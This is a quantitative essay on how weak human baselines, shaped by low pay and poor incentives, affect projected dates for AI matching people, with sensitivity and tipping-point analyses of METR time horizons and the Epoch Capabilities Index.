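Readers can judge a baseline only if researchers describe how they produced it. Wei and colleagues drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They condensed their recommendations into a checklist, applied it to 115 baselines and published the data, which are the basis for their criticism of existing baselines. A baseline that falls short of the checklist can still be fair, because the participants may have tried hard even if the researchers documented the study poorly.

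Researchers in a neighbouring field, which studies how crowd workers make decisions with AI, report pay inconsistently. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers from this field. Base pay was mentioned in 83, around 40 of which mentioned no bonus, and nine papers described neither. Researchers mostly gave no reason for the amount they chose, although a few referred to a minimum wage or a platform's recommendation. A minimum wage may be a reasonable guide to what a crowd worker could earn elsewhere, but it would be a poor guide for a software engineer.

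Kaur and colleagues provide a reporting template and a public repository where researchers can record their pay schemes and the reasons for them. Recording the reasons would help evaluators learn from one another, since a figure such as "$12 an hour" is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers wanted the pay to achieve.

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, requires evaluators to report at least the number of participants and their qualifications, scores, time and resources. For full credit, evaluators must also describe how they recruited and motivated participants, how long participants spent on a typical question, and any signs of poor motivation. STREAM gives financial rewards for high performance as an example of a strong incentive.

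A company can therefore meet STREAM's minimum standard without mentioning pay. Even full credit would not guarantee a strong baseline, because the standard covers the quality of the report rather than the quality of the test. An evaluator who paid experts a flat $5 could receive full credit for saying so, although readers would then know to distrust the result. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that evaluators who omit a human baseline because of its cost give a rough estimate of that cost.

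### Finding people who will work without AI

Skilled people are becoming less willing to work without AI. METR (2026) encountered this in an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. On tasks where they couldn't use AI, they were in much the same position as baseliners.

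METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first study, which ran from February to June 2025, and $50 an hour in its second, which began in August 2025. More developers declined to take part in the second study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI, but that the pay cut probably contributed. Because expectations and pay both changed between the studies, the results can't show how much of the reluctance $150 an hour would have overcome.

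METR says the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. It may also be less severe for baseliners, who lose no progress on their own projects by working slowly on someone else's task. But AI can raise what they could earn on other work. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. A freelancer who charges a fixed $1,000 for a job like that earns $500 an hour with AI and $50 without it. Most jobs don't speed up that much, and clients may start paying less for work that AI speeds up, but $100 an hour for unaided work is no longer clearly attractive.

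The developers who still agree to take part may be unusual. Some may be so good at unaided programming that AI adds little, which would raise the baseline. Others may be slow to adopt new tools. Participants may also be out of practice at working without AI, so a baseline from 2026 could be lower than one from the same people in 2023.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which would suit tasks that take a few hours better than tasks that take a week. Evaluators could also let people use AI. That would measure how well people and AI work together, which an employer might find useful, but not whether the AI alone is better than a person alone. Or evaluators could reuse human results from before AI tools became common, provided that the tasks have stayed private and the evaluators say how old the results are.

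Repeating a study is also expensive. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that if reviewers ask for a newer model, researchers have to recruit new participants for an uplift study, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark. A baseline of people working alone is easier to reuse because a new model can attempt the old tasks, but it becomes outdated if the tasks leak or if the tools and habits of the people it represents change.

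The interviews provide little evidence about how AI companies run such studies. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who took part worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were not expected to become public because of commercial or security concerns.

### An illustrative budget

In January, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon study wrote for METR (2026) that building tasks and collecting human baselines are both "super expensive". The budget below uses illustrative amounts to show what a strong baseline for week-long tasks might cost. The bonus line assumes that 60% of attempts succeed and that each success earns $50 per hour worked.

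| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 100 tasks × 3 people × 40 hours × $100 | $1,200,000 |
| Success bonuses | 180 successes × 40 hours × $50 | $360,000 |
| Total | | $1,560,000 |

The total leaves out recruitment, screening, practice, supervision and the cost of building the tasks. If the tasks need specialists who charge $200 an hour, pay alone would come to $2.4 million. The 12,000 hours are almost five times what METR's contractors and staff spent on attempts for the original study. If each person could spare two weeks, the evaluator would need 150 people.

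This would give a fairly precise average. If the true success rate were 60%, the rate measured from 300 independent attempts would usually be within about six percentage points of it. The margin would be wider in practice, because some tasks are much harder than others and the same people would attempt more than one. Results for individual tasks would still be imprecise, with only three people attempting each.

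A cheaper approach is to keep an existing baseline and repeat a random sample of its tasks under better conditions. Twenty tasks with three people each would cost $240,000 before bonuses, and the measured success rate would usually be within about 12 points of the true one. That should be precise enough to detect whether low effort had lowered the original baseline by 30 points, but not by five.

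## How a crossover date moves when the human baseline rises

Few evaluators will spend more than a million dollars on a stronger human baseline before they publish a projection, but they can still calculate how one would change the crossover date. They can use a *sensitivity analysis*, which recomputes a result under different assumptions. In this case, they assume a *hypothetical stronger baseline*, meaning human performance above the measured level.

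### Straight and exponential trends

Suppose AI scores rise in a straight line by *s* points a year. If the human baseline is *d* points higher than measured, AI reaches it later by:

delay in years = *d* ÷ *s*

If an AI scores 50% on a test and gains 10 points a year, it will take two years to match people who score 70%. If people would score 75% with better pay, it will take two and a half years. The AI's current score affects the crossover date but not the six-month delay, which is the rise in the baseline divided by the AI's yearly gain. The same calculation works for Brier scores, which ForecastBench uses to project when AI will match expert forecasters, except that a stronger baseline has a lower score.

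METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so the delay depends on how many times higher the target is. If the new target is *k* times the old one:

delay = doubling time × log2(*k*)

Here log2(*k*) is the number of doublings needed to multiply something by *k*. It is 1 for a target twice as high and about 3.3 for one ten times as high.

| Doubling time | Target 2 times higher | 3 times higher | 10 times higher |
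|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 7 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |

The two shorter doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR announced the original trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it argued that even a tenfold measurement error would change arrival dates by only about two years.

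Overestimating the AI makes a projected crossover date too early, just as underestimating the people does. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% cut to every model's horizon would delay the projected date by about four months if horizons double every seven months.

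Both formulas assume the error is the same size all along the trend. A single value of *k* is too simple if people gave up more often on longer tasks, as METR's contractors probably did.

### Slow trends make the baseline matter more

Raising the human baseline delays a crossover less when AI scores are rising faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. A human baseline five points higher would therefore delay a crossover by about four months on the faster trend and ten months on the slower one.

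Progress may have sped up again since then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If other developers' models sped up by the same factor, every delay would be about half as long.

A flattening trend has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI's score rises by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on. The AI reaches a human baseline 10 points above its starting score after one year, and a baseline 15 points above it after two. It never reaches a baseline 20 points above it, because its total gains approach 20 but never get there. A modest rise in the human baseline can therefore remove the crossover.

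The shape of the trend can affect the projected date far more than the height of the human baseline does. A forum post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, gives an example from the AI Futures model, which projects when AI will become superintelligent. By default, each doubling of the time horizon in the model is a little easier than the last. If each doubling is equally hard instead, the projected date moves from July 2034 to after 2045. If the time horizon doubled steadily every seven months, a target would have to be almost half a million times higher to delay the date by eleven years.

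Past data are not enough to determine which shape is right. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Three showed clear acceleration, but several curves fitted them well enough that it could not determine a precise growth rate. A straight line best fitted the fourth, which is based on machine-learning tasks in which models have no outside tools and get five attempts to submit working code.

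The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. If AI is improving more slowly in other fields, weak baselines distort crossover dates more in those fields.

### Human groups on an AI scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) projects crossover dates for several human groups. It uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

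The Policy Lab added human groups as if they were models, using scores from published studies. The last column below shows what would happen if each group's capability were 0.5 units higher.

| Group | Capability | Crossover date | Date with a baseline 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | July 2023 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | September 2024 |
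| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | May 2028 |

The trend rises by 3.98 units in the 58 months between the first and last crossover, or about 0.82 units a year, so raising the human baseline by 0.5 units delays each date by about seven months. An increase of 0.5 units is substantial, since a committee of domain experts, at 2.97, is only 0.43 units above a single expert.

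Ho and colleagues found a slower trend of 0.55 units a year, although their estimate for the period after April 2024 was 0.69. The scales differ somewhat because the Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks and moved the zero point. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 1.72 units below the top performers on the Policy Lab's scale. AI would close that gap in about 25 months at 0.82 units a year, but would take just over three years at 0.55.

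Most human groups have only two to four scores. The top-performer level rests on two scores of 90%, one from the top player on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures, and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on hard maths problems. The Policy Lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the top-performer crossover, but this leaves out uncertainty about how good top performers are. An error of just 0.34 units in their level would move the date by five months, half the width of the interval.

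The average-human level depends partly on the crowd workers' MMLU score, which is probably a weak baseline. But AI passed that level so long ago that correcting the baseline would only change the estimated date of a past crossover.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. The eight benchmarks the Policy Lab removed are easy for people but were designed to be hard for AI. When it put them back, average humans ranked above domain experts, because researchers had mostly tested average humans on benchmarks that are easy for people and experts on benchmarks that are hard for people.

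The Policy Lab's follow-up, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four separate skills. By late August, AI had probably passed every human group on scientific knowledge. The follow-up projects that AI will match domain experts on abstract puzzles in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. It also reclassifies the Olympiad medallist from top performer to domain expert.

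In four of its ten runs, the follow-up placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by a few months to years. According to the Policy Lab, better human baselines would be the best way to make the dates more precise.

### What a few extra points are worth

To use these results, we need to know how many units a better human score is worth. In Ho and colleagues' model, a score depends on capability through an S-shaped curve, and each benchmark has its own slope. If a group's score rises from *p* to *q*, its capability on that benchmark rises by:

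*d* = [ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) − ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))] ÷ slope

The table applies this to a benchmark with a slope of 1, assuming that AI improves by 0.82 units a year.

| Human score rises | Increase in capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From 70% to 73% | 0.15 | 2 months |
| From 57% to 69% | 0.52 | 8 months |
| From 70% to 80% | 0.54 | 8 months |
| From 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 11 months |

The first row shows a gain of 3 points, the difference between the ChatBench pilots with and without a bonus. The gain in the second row is close to the one from paying the Haifa students one shekel per correct answer. The last row has the longest delay because going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors.

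On a benchmark with a slope of 2, each delay would be half as long. The delays would also be shorter if the group had other scores that did not improve, because the model fits one capability to all of them.

### Working backwards from a chosen year

We can choose a year and calculate how much stronger people would have to be to push the crossover past it, rather than guess how much stronger they could be. Medical researchers call this a *tipping-point analysis*. They use it when patients drop out of a trial and nobody knows how those patients would have done, which is much the same problem as when a baseliner quits. As Tompsett, Leacy and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the use of the not-at-random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure*, researchers assume a larger and larger difference between the missing patients and the rest until the trial's conclusion changes, then ask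 experts whether a difference that large is plausible.

This reasoning was in use before it had a name. EQUATOR Network's *12e. Statistical methods* describes how Cornfield and colleagues used it in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers were nine times as likely to get the disease. A hidden factor could explain this only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed extremely unlikely.

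For a straight trend, the tipping point is:

tipping point = *s* × years between the projected date and the chosen year's end

The Policy Lab estimates that AI passed domain experts in May 2025. Experts would have to be about 1.3 units stronger to move that crossover past the end of 2026, about 19 months later. On a benchmark where they now score 70%, they would have to score 90% if the slope is 1, or 97% if it is 2.

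Better pay is unlikely to achieve that. The gains from pay in the table above correspond to 0.15 to 0.52 units, and the Nairobi students barely improved with a month's income at stake. Even the gap between the two expert scores the Policy Lab used for GPQA Diamond, 70% and 81%, corresponds to only about 0.6 units at a slope of 1.

This crossover has already happened, so we can also check it without relying on a trend. In the follow-up's data, the best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%.

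The claim that AI will pass top performers by the end of 2028 is weaker. The projected date is about 14 months before that deadline, so the tipping point is a rise of about 1 unit in the human baseline. If people who scored 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 could have scored 96%, the crossover would move into 2029. We can't rule that out because we have only two people's scores.

An even smaller rise in the baseline would extend the confidence interval past the chosen year. The interval for top performers ends in March 2028, so a baseline about 0.6 units higher would push its upper end into 2029. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide to handling missing patient questionnaires, shows the same distinction with simulated data. A treatment's estimated benefit disappears if the missing patients were 7.2 points worse off than assumed, but its confidence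 interval already includes zero at about 4.7 points. The guide compares the 7.2 points with observed differences of 4 to 6 points and classes the result as "sensitive".

Evaluators should decide what range is plausible before they calculate the tipping point. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a value as implausible because it would overturn the conclusion they prefer.

### When to call a date robust

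Medical researchers sometimes commit in advance to how they will interpret such an analysis. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of therapies for language loss, says the researchers will consider the result equivocal if plausible assumptions about missing data can overturn it.

A crossover date is *robust* for a chosen year if it falls before the end of that year for every combination of plausible stronger baseline and trend that fits the data reasonably well. Evaluators should apply this test to the whole confidence interval as well as the central date.

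Varying the baseline and the trend together matters because a change in one can leave less room for a change in the other. Two trials described in *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* used tipping-point analyses that varied two assumptions at once. For the top-performer claim, a trend of 0.55 units a year puts the crossover in September 2028. The tipping point then falls from about 1 unit to 0.15, so a baseline rise of just over 0.15 units would delay the crossover past the end of 2028. The 2028 date is therefore not robust, since 0.15 units is only about one more percentage point for someone who scored 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1.

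The same projection is much safer for the end of 2030, because even on the slower trend, top performers would have to be about 1.25 units stronger to delay the crossover beyond that year.

A robust date can still be wrong if AI progress departs from every trend considered. It also applies only to the tasks tested, so AI could outperform experts on exam questions by that date and still do worse than them at their jobs.

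## Recomputing METR-based dates with hypothetical stronger baselines

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* projects when AI will be more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks of every length, then repeats the projection for hypothetical people who succeed more often. The date moves by only seven and a half months, but most of that stability comes from the kind of trend the paper fits, and the human-relative horizons behind the dates change enormously.

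### Where two curves meet

The post uses the same kind of S-shaped curve for people and AI systems:

chance of success = σ(*a* − *b* × log2 *t*)

Here *t* is the task length in minutes, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. The intercept *a* determines how often someone succeeds on one-minute tasks, and the slope *b* how much their chances fall each time the task length doubles.

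The curve for METR's contractors has a slope of 0.38 and a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, which implies an intercept of about 2.51. On this curve, they complete 92% of one-minute tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks.

An AI system and the contractors are equally reliable where their curves cross. Setting the two formulas equal gives the human-relative time horizon, *H*:

log2 *H* = (*a*_AI − *a*_human) ÷ (*b*_AI − *b*_human)

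The AI systems in the post do better than the contractors on short tasks, but their success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the contractors. But the contractors are more reliable on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours, so GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about 4.5 hours.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a slope of 0.58 and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, which implies an intercept of about 4.27. The formula then gives (4.27 − 2.51) ÷ (0.58 − 0.38) = 8.8, and 2^8.8 is about 440.

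If an AI system's slope fell to 0.38 while its intercept stayed above 2.51, the curves would never cross, and the AI would be ahead at every length. The post's dates are projections of when this will happen.

### Two hypothetical baselines

METR's pay scheme gave contractors a reason to quit, so the recomputation also uses two hypothetical baselines, in which people would complete 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks. Both keep the measured intercept (*a* = 2.51) and change only the slope (*b*). Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, and log2 of 960 is about 9.9. For a 50% success rate, *a* − *b* × 9.9 must equal zero, so *b* is 2.51 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.25. For 80%, it must equal 1.39, so *b* is about 0.11.

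| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Human slope | Projected date for AI to exceed people at every length |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured curve) | 0.38 | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 0.25 | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 0.11 | 16 April 2027 |

The next table shows what the three human curves imply at other task lengths, along with two AI models from late 2025. The percentages are approximate because they use the post's rounded figures.

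| Task length | Measured people | 50% baseline | 80% baseline | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 84% | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 86% | 70% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 62% | 83% | 42% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 80% | 19% | 33% |
| 167 hours | 7% | 30% | 73% | 3% | 11% |

On the measured curve, skilled programmers fail more than one in five ten-minute tasks. That is a very low success rate for them, and it suggests that something other than ability held them back.

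The 80% baseline is extremely demanding on long tasks, because it implies that people would still succeed half the time on tasks that take decades of full-time work. This is close to assuming that a capable person can eventually do almost anything. Many readers may find that assumption natural, but no test has used tasks nearly that long.

### From 444 billion minutes to 36

The post ends with METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out when the post was nearly finished. The model's slope was 0.40, almost the same as the contractors' 0.38. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an intercept of about 3.27. The formula then divides 0.76 by 0.02 and gives a human-relative horizon of hundreds of billions of minutes. The post's figure, calculated with unrounded parameters, is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

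The analysis warns against taking this number literally, because a small error in either slope changes it greatly. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.42, its human-relative horizon would be about 8 million minutes. With a slope of 0.45, it would be about 100,000 minutes.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had made all its AI curves slightly too shallow. The post used the earlier fits, so Opus 4.5's true slope was probably steeper than 0.40. The human slope may also have been too shallow if METR fitted it in the same way.

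Against the 50% baseline, Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's falls from 440 minutes to 39.4, which puts it slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. Against the 80% baseline, the same formula would give horizons of about 6 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Which model looks better therefore depends on the human baseline. Opus 4.5 is much stronger on long tasks, but Codex-Max is stronger on short ones, and a stronger baseline moves the crossing point to where short-task performance matters more. The small gap between 35.9 and 39.4 minutes means little. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so a curve that assumes steadily rising difficulty is unreliable around those lengths.

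The human-relative horizon can also fall when a model improves. METR tested how its curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would change if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, with the 50% horizon falling from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubling to just over two hours. With the measured human baseline, those figures imply that the human-relative horizon would fall from trillions of minutes to roughly 100 hours. The model would no longer appear to beat people on tasks of a month or more, even though it would be strictly better than before.

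A commenter on the post similarly suspected that Opus 4.5's long horizon came more from surprising failures on easier tasks than from strength on hard ones. The author agreed that the model's intercept was slightly worse than those of earlier models and that its shallower slope explains most of the jump.

### Why the dates barely move

The post's dates assume that the human-relative horizon follows a *hyperbolic* trend, which reaches infinity on a particular date. A simple example is:

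*H* = *A* ÷ (*D* − today's date)

The constant *A* sets the scale, and *D* is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon doubles each time the time left before *D* halves. If it is 40 minutes one year before *D*, it reaches 80 minutes after six months, 160 after nine and 320 after ten and a half, then grows without limit over the last six weeks.

A stronger human baseline lowers every AI horizon. The author refits the curve to the lower horizons, but any such hyperbola still has a finite end date. When the horizons double many times just before that date, even a large change in them can move the date very little.

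An exponential trend has no date at which AI would exceed people on tasks of every length. The human-relative horizon would keep doubling but never become infinite, whichever human baseline we used.

A third option is to extrapolate the AI slopes directly. The author tried this with OpenAI's models, excluding GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found that they would reach the human slope of 0.38 around 2029, with large error bounds. The author trusts this date less than the others because the slopes are very noisy. Release dates explain only about 30% of the variation in the slopes, compared with over 80% for the horizons.

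We can extend this calculation to the stronger baselines. If OpenAI's slope was 0.58 in November 2025, falls steadily to 0.38 by mid-2029 and keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches 0.25 in about 2031 and 0.11 in about 2034. The stronger baseline would then delay the crossover by five years instead of seven and a half months.

### The evidence for a hyperbola

The author justifies preferring the hyperbola with *Akaike weights*, which compare how well different curves fit the same data and penalize curves that have more adjustable parameters. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola gets a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential is slightly ahead, at 0.55 to 0.45. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author cautions that the results change a lot depending on which models it includes.

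For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits its own measure much better than a hyperbola does. That doesn't contradict the post, because the two measures can follow different trends.

The post also argues on theoretical grounds that if AI slopes keep getting shallower, the denominator in the formula for *H* will reach zero on some date. But a commenter pointed out that the formula gives the logarithm of *H*. If the AI slopes change linearly, the logarithm follows a hyperbola, and *H* itself grows even faster near the end. If the slopes stay constant and the intercepts rise steadily, *H* grows exponentially. The theory therefore doesn't lead to the curve fitted in the post. The post mentions that a curve could instead be derived from the formula, which would require assumptions about how the slopes and intercepts change.

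Much depends on whether AI slopes are getting shallower. The same commenter calculated the ratio of each model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, which is larger when the slope is shallower. For OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 with no obvious trend. Opus 4.5's was 10.6. The author replied that a regression on METR's official figures does show a trend for OpenAI's models, with a p-value of about 0.04. Across all companies, the trend became statistically significant only when the author added Opus 4.5.

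To match the slope of the 50% baseline, a model would need a 50% horizon about 44 times as long as its 80% horizon, and no model in this exchange has a ratio near 44.

Later work gives more reason to doubt the trend in slopes. When METR compared ways of predicting how AI systems would do on task families left out of the fit, giving every system the same slope worked best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on METR's data, where a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. A single model's fitted slope seems to be mostly noise, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.40 may be weak evidence of a difference between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5.

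A shared slope can also explain why the human-relative horizon grows so quickly. If every AI system has slope *b*, then for each doubling of the 50% horizon:

doublings of *H* = *b* ÷ (*b* − *b*_human)

With an AI slope of 0.58 and a human slope of 0.38, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon produces 2.9 doublings of the human-relative horizon. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the human-relative horizon would double every 2.3 months, close to the post's figure of 1.9. Most of the apparent speed could therefore come from the weak human baseline, because its slope is not much shallower than the AI's. The human-relative horizon would double every 3.8 months against the 50% baseline and every 5.5 months against the 80% baseline.

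### A date that an exponential trend can give

We can still use an exponential trend to project when AI will match people on tasks up to a chosen length. Sixteen hours is a sensible choice, because METR considers measurements above that unreliable.

With a shared slope of 0.58, an AI system needs a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours to match the measured people on 16-hour tasks. It needs a horizon of 16 hours, by definition, to match the 50% baseline and about 84 hours to match the 80% baseline. Each step up in the human baseline therefore raises the required horizon roughly fivefold. The table compares the resulting delays with those in the post.

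| Trend | Delay when human success rises from 22% to 50% | Further delay when it rises from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The post's hyperbola (tasks of every length) | 4 months | 4 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days (up to 16 hours) | 6 months | 7 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days (up to 16 hours) | 9 months | 10 months |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months (up to 16 hours) | 15 months | 17 months |

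The exponential delays are longer even though the target is much easier. On METR's long-run trend, with its seven-month doubling time, replacing the measured people with the 80% baseline would delay the crossover by more than two and a half years.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the growth rate affects the projected date much more than the starting horizon does. They calculated that AI would go from o1's 39-minute horizon to a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

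The growth rate may well keep rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI systems doing AI research. If better AI keeps speeding up that research, the trend could become faster than exponential. That would support earlier dates than an exponential does, but it wouldn't show whether AI slopes are approaching the human one.

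### People who also do better on short tasks

Both hypothetical baselines leave performance on the shortest tasks almost unchanged, because the intercept stays at 2.51. But better incentives would probably help on short tasks too, since a contractor who submits a quick guess on a ten-minute task also lowers the human curve.

Suppose well-motivated people would complete 95% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks. Their slope would be about 0.45 and their intercept about 4.43. They would do as well as the post's 50% baseline on 16-hour tasks, but much better on shorter ones.

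Claude Opus 4.5 would do worse than these people at every task length METR has tested, with a success rate of 87% to their 95% on ten-minute tasks and 71% to their 86% on one-hour tasks. Its curve is less steep than theirs, so the two cross, but only at a task length of about 50 years. A single human-relative horizon would then be misleading, because it would mark the length above which the AI does better.

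This example also shows that the AI must match the human slope and have a higher intercept. The AI's intercept was already higher than the measured baseline's, so the author could focus on the slope, but a baseline with a higher intercept would require new projections of both parameters.

### Far beyond the tested lengths

"Every length" includes tasks that nobody has attempted. METR paid contractors for at most eight hours per task, so even the 22% at 16 hours is mostly extrapolated. METR notes that no task in its enlarged 2026 suite was longer than 30 hours. The author acknowledges this problem and would prefer direct measurements of people on longer tasks, but considers extrapolation a reasonable substitute given the cost.

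The post's estimate that people would complete about 3% of one-month tasks depends on what counts as a month. The curve gives 3% at 720 hours, the length of a calendar month. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, because people can't work around the clock. At that length, the curve gives about 7%. The 50% and 80% baselines give 30% and 73%, respectively.

The same choice affects the post's exponential projections, which have AI reaching a one-month horizon in December 2026 on the human-relative measure and November 2030 on METR's 50% measure. Going from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 440 minutes in November 2025 to 720 hours would take about 6.6 doublings, or just under 13 months at the post's rate. That matches the December 2026 date, so the post probably uses calendar hours. A month of 167 working hours would require about two fewer doublings, which would move the dates to around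 August 2026 and September 2029. The second date would be close to Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029.

### Turning failed attempts into successes

The post doesn't explain why 50% and 80% are plausible figures for well-motivated people. One way to justify a hypothetical baseline is to ask how many of the contractors' failures would have to become successes:

share of failures to reclassify = (new success rate − measured rate) ÷ (1 − measured rate)

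To raise the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50%, we would have to reclassify 36% of the failures as successes. To raise it to 80%, we would have to reclassify 74%. The shares are similar for shorter tasks. On one-hour tasks, the same two curves require reclassifying 39% and 68% of the failures.

We can break the share down further:

share to reclassify = share of failures in which people quit or guessed × chance that they would have succeeded by continuing

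If 60% of the failures came from people who quit or guessed, and 60% of those people would have succeeded by continuing, then 36% of the failures would have been successes, just enough to reach the 50% baseline. But people tend to quit when a task is going badly. The stuck programmer in the earlier examples had only a 30% chance of success if she continued. If every failure on 16-hour tasks came from someone in her position, and all of them had continued, human success would have risen from 22% to only 45%.

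The 80% baseline is harder to defend. Even if every failure came from quitting or guessing, reaching 80% would require three in four of the people who failed to succeed by continuing. That is unlikely, because some contractors lacked the expertise for the task, as Kwa and colleagues noted. The figure might still be right for specialists with plenty of time, but they would be a different reference group.

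METR could use its recordings to estimate the first part of the formula, the share of failed attempts that were quits or guesses. Reviewers could watch a random sample of failed attempts and label the reason for each. If they labelled 25 out of 50 as quits or guesses, the true share would probably be between 36% and 64%. The recordings can't show how many of those people would have succeeded if they had kept working, so METR would have to pay some of them to return to the task or state a range of assumptions.

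The whole human curve would then need refitting, because reclassifying failures at every length would change the intercept as well as the slope. The post's analysis doesn't allow for this.

Reclassifying attempts would also increase the estimated task lengths and so change *H* in minutes, but it would not change which side is more reliable on a given task, because both sides attempted the same tasks. Errors in task length therefore matter less when we compare success rates directly.

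### Imperfect human data or a fixed threshold

The author prefers even weak human data to METR's fixed thresholds, which have no known link to how often people succeed. If people complete only 7% of month-long tasks of a certain kind, an AI that completes 20% of them already outperforms people, even though its 50% horizon is much shorter than a month.

The formula also shows that a fixed threshold is a hypothetical baseline. METR's 50% horizon corresponds to setting both *a* and *b* to zero, which means comparing an AI with imaginary people who succeed half the time on tasks of every length. That baseline is far too easy to beat on one-minute tasks and, if the measured curve is even roughly right, too hard to beat on very long ones.

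The author argues that whether a competent professional can reliably finish a long task depends on what makes it long. A month of routine programming consists of many easy steps, but METR's longer tasks also tend to be more difficult, and a month-long task that continued this pattern might be more like proving a tricky theorem. A commenter asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance on a year-long task, and whether those who failed would still fail given ten years. The human curve is ambiguous on this point because it combines people who lacked the ability with people who needed more time.

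Kwa and colleagues at METR also use human comparisons. They chose one month as a milestone partly because Richard Ngo had earlier defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the task. That definition sets no fixed success rate. Kwa and colleagues also say that an AI able to complete every task that experts can, with at least 50% success, would have an infinite 50% horizon. The author objects that people might not reach 50% on the longest tasks themselves, in which case an AI could equal them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon.

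Another commenter questioned what the results mean in practice and asked for evidence that Claude was already a "supercoder". The author had not claimed that it was. In the author's view, Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's existing baseline, which doesn't make it better than software engineers with proper incentives.

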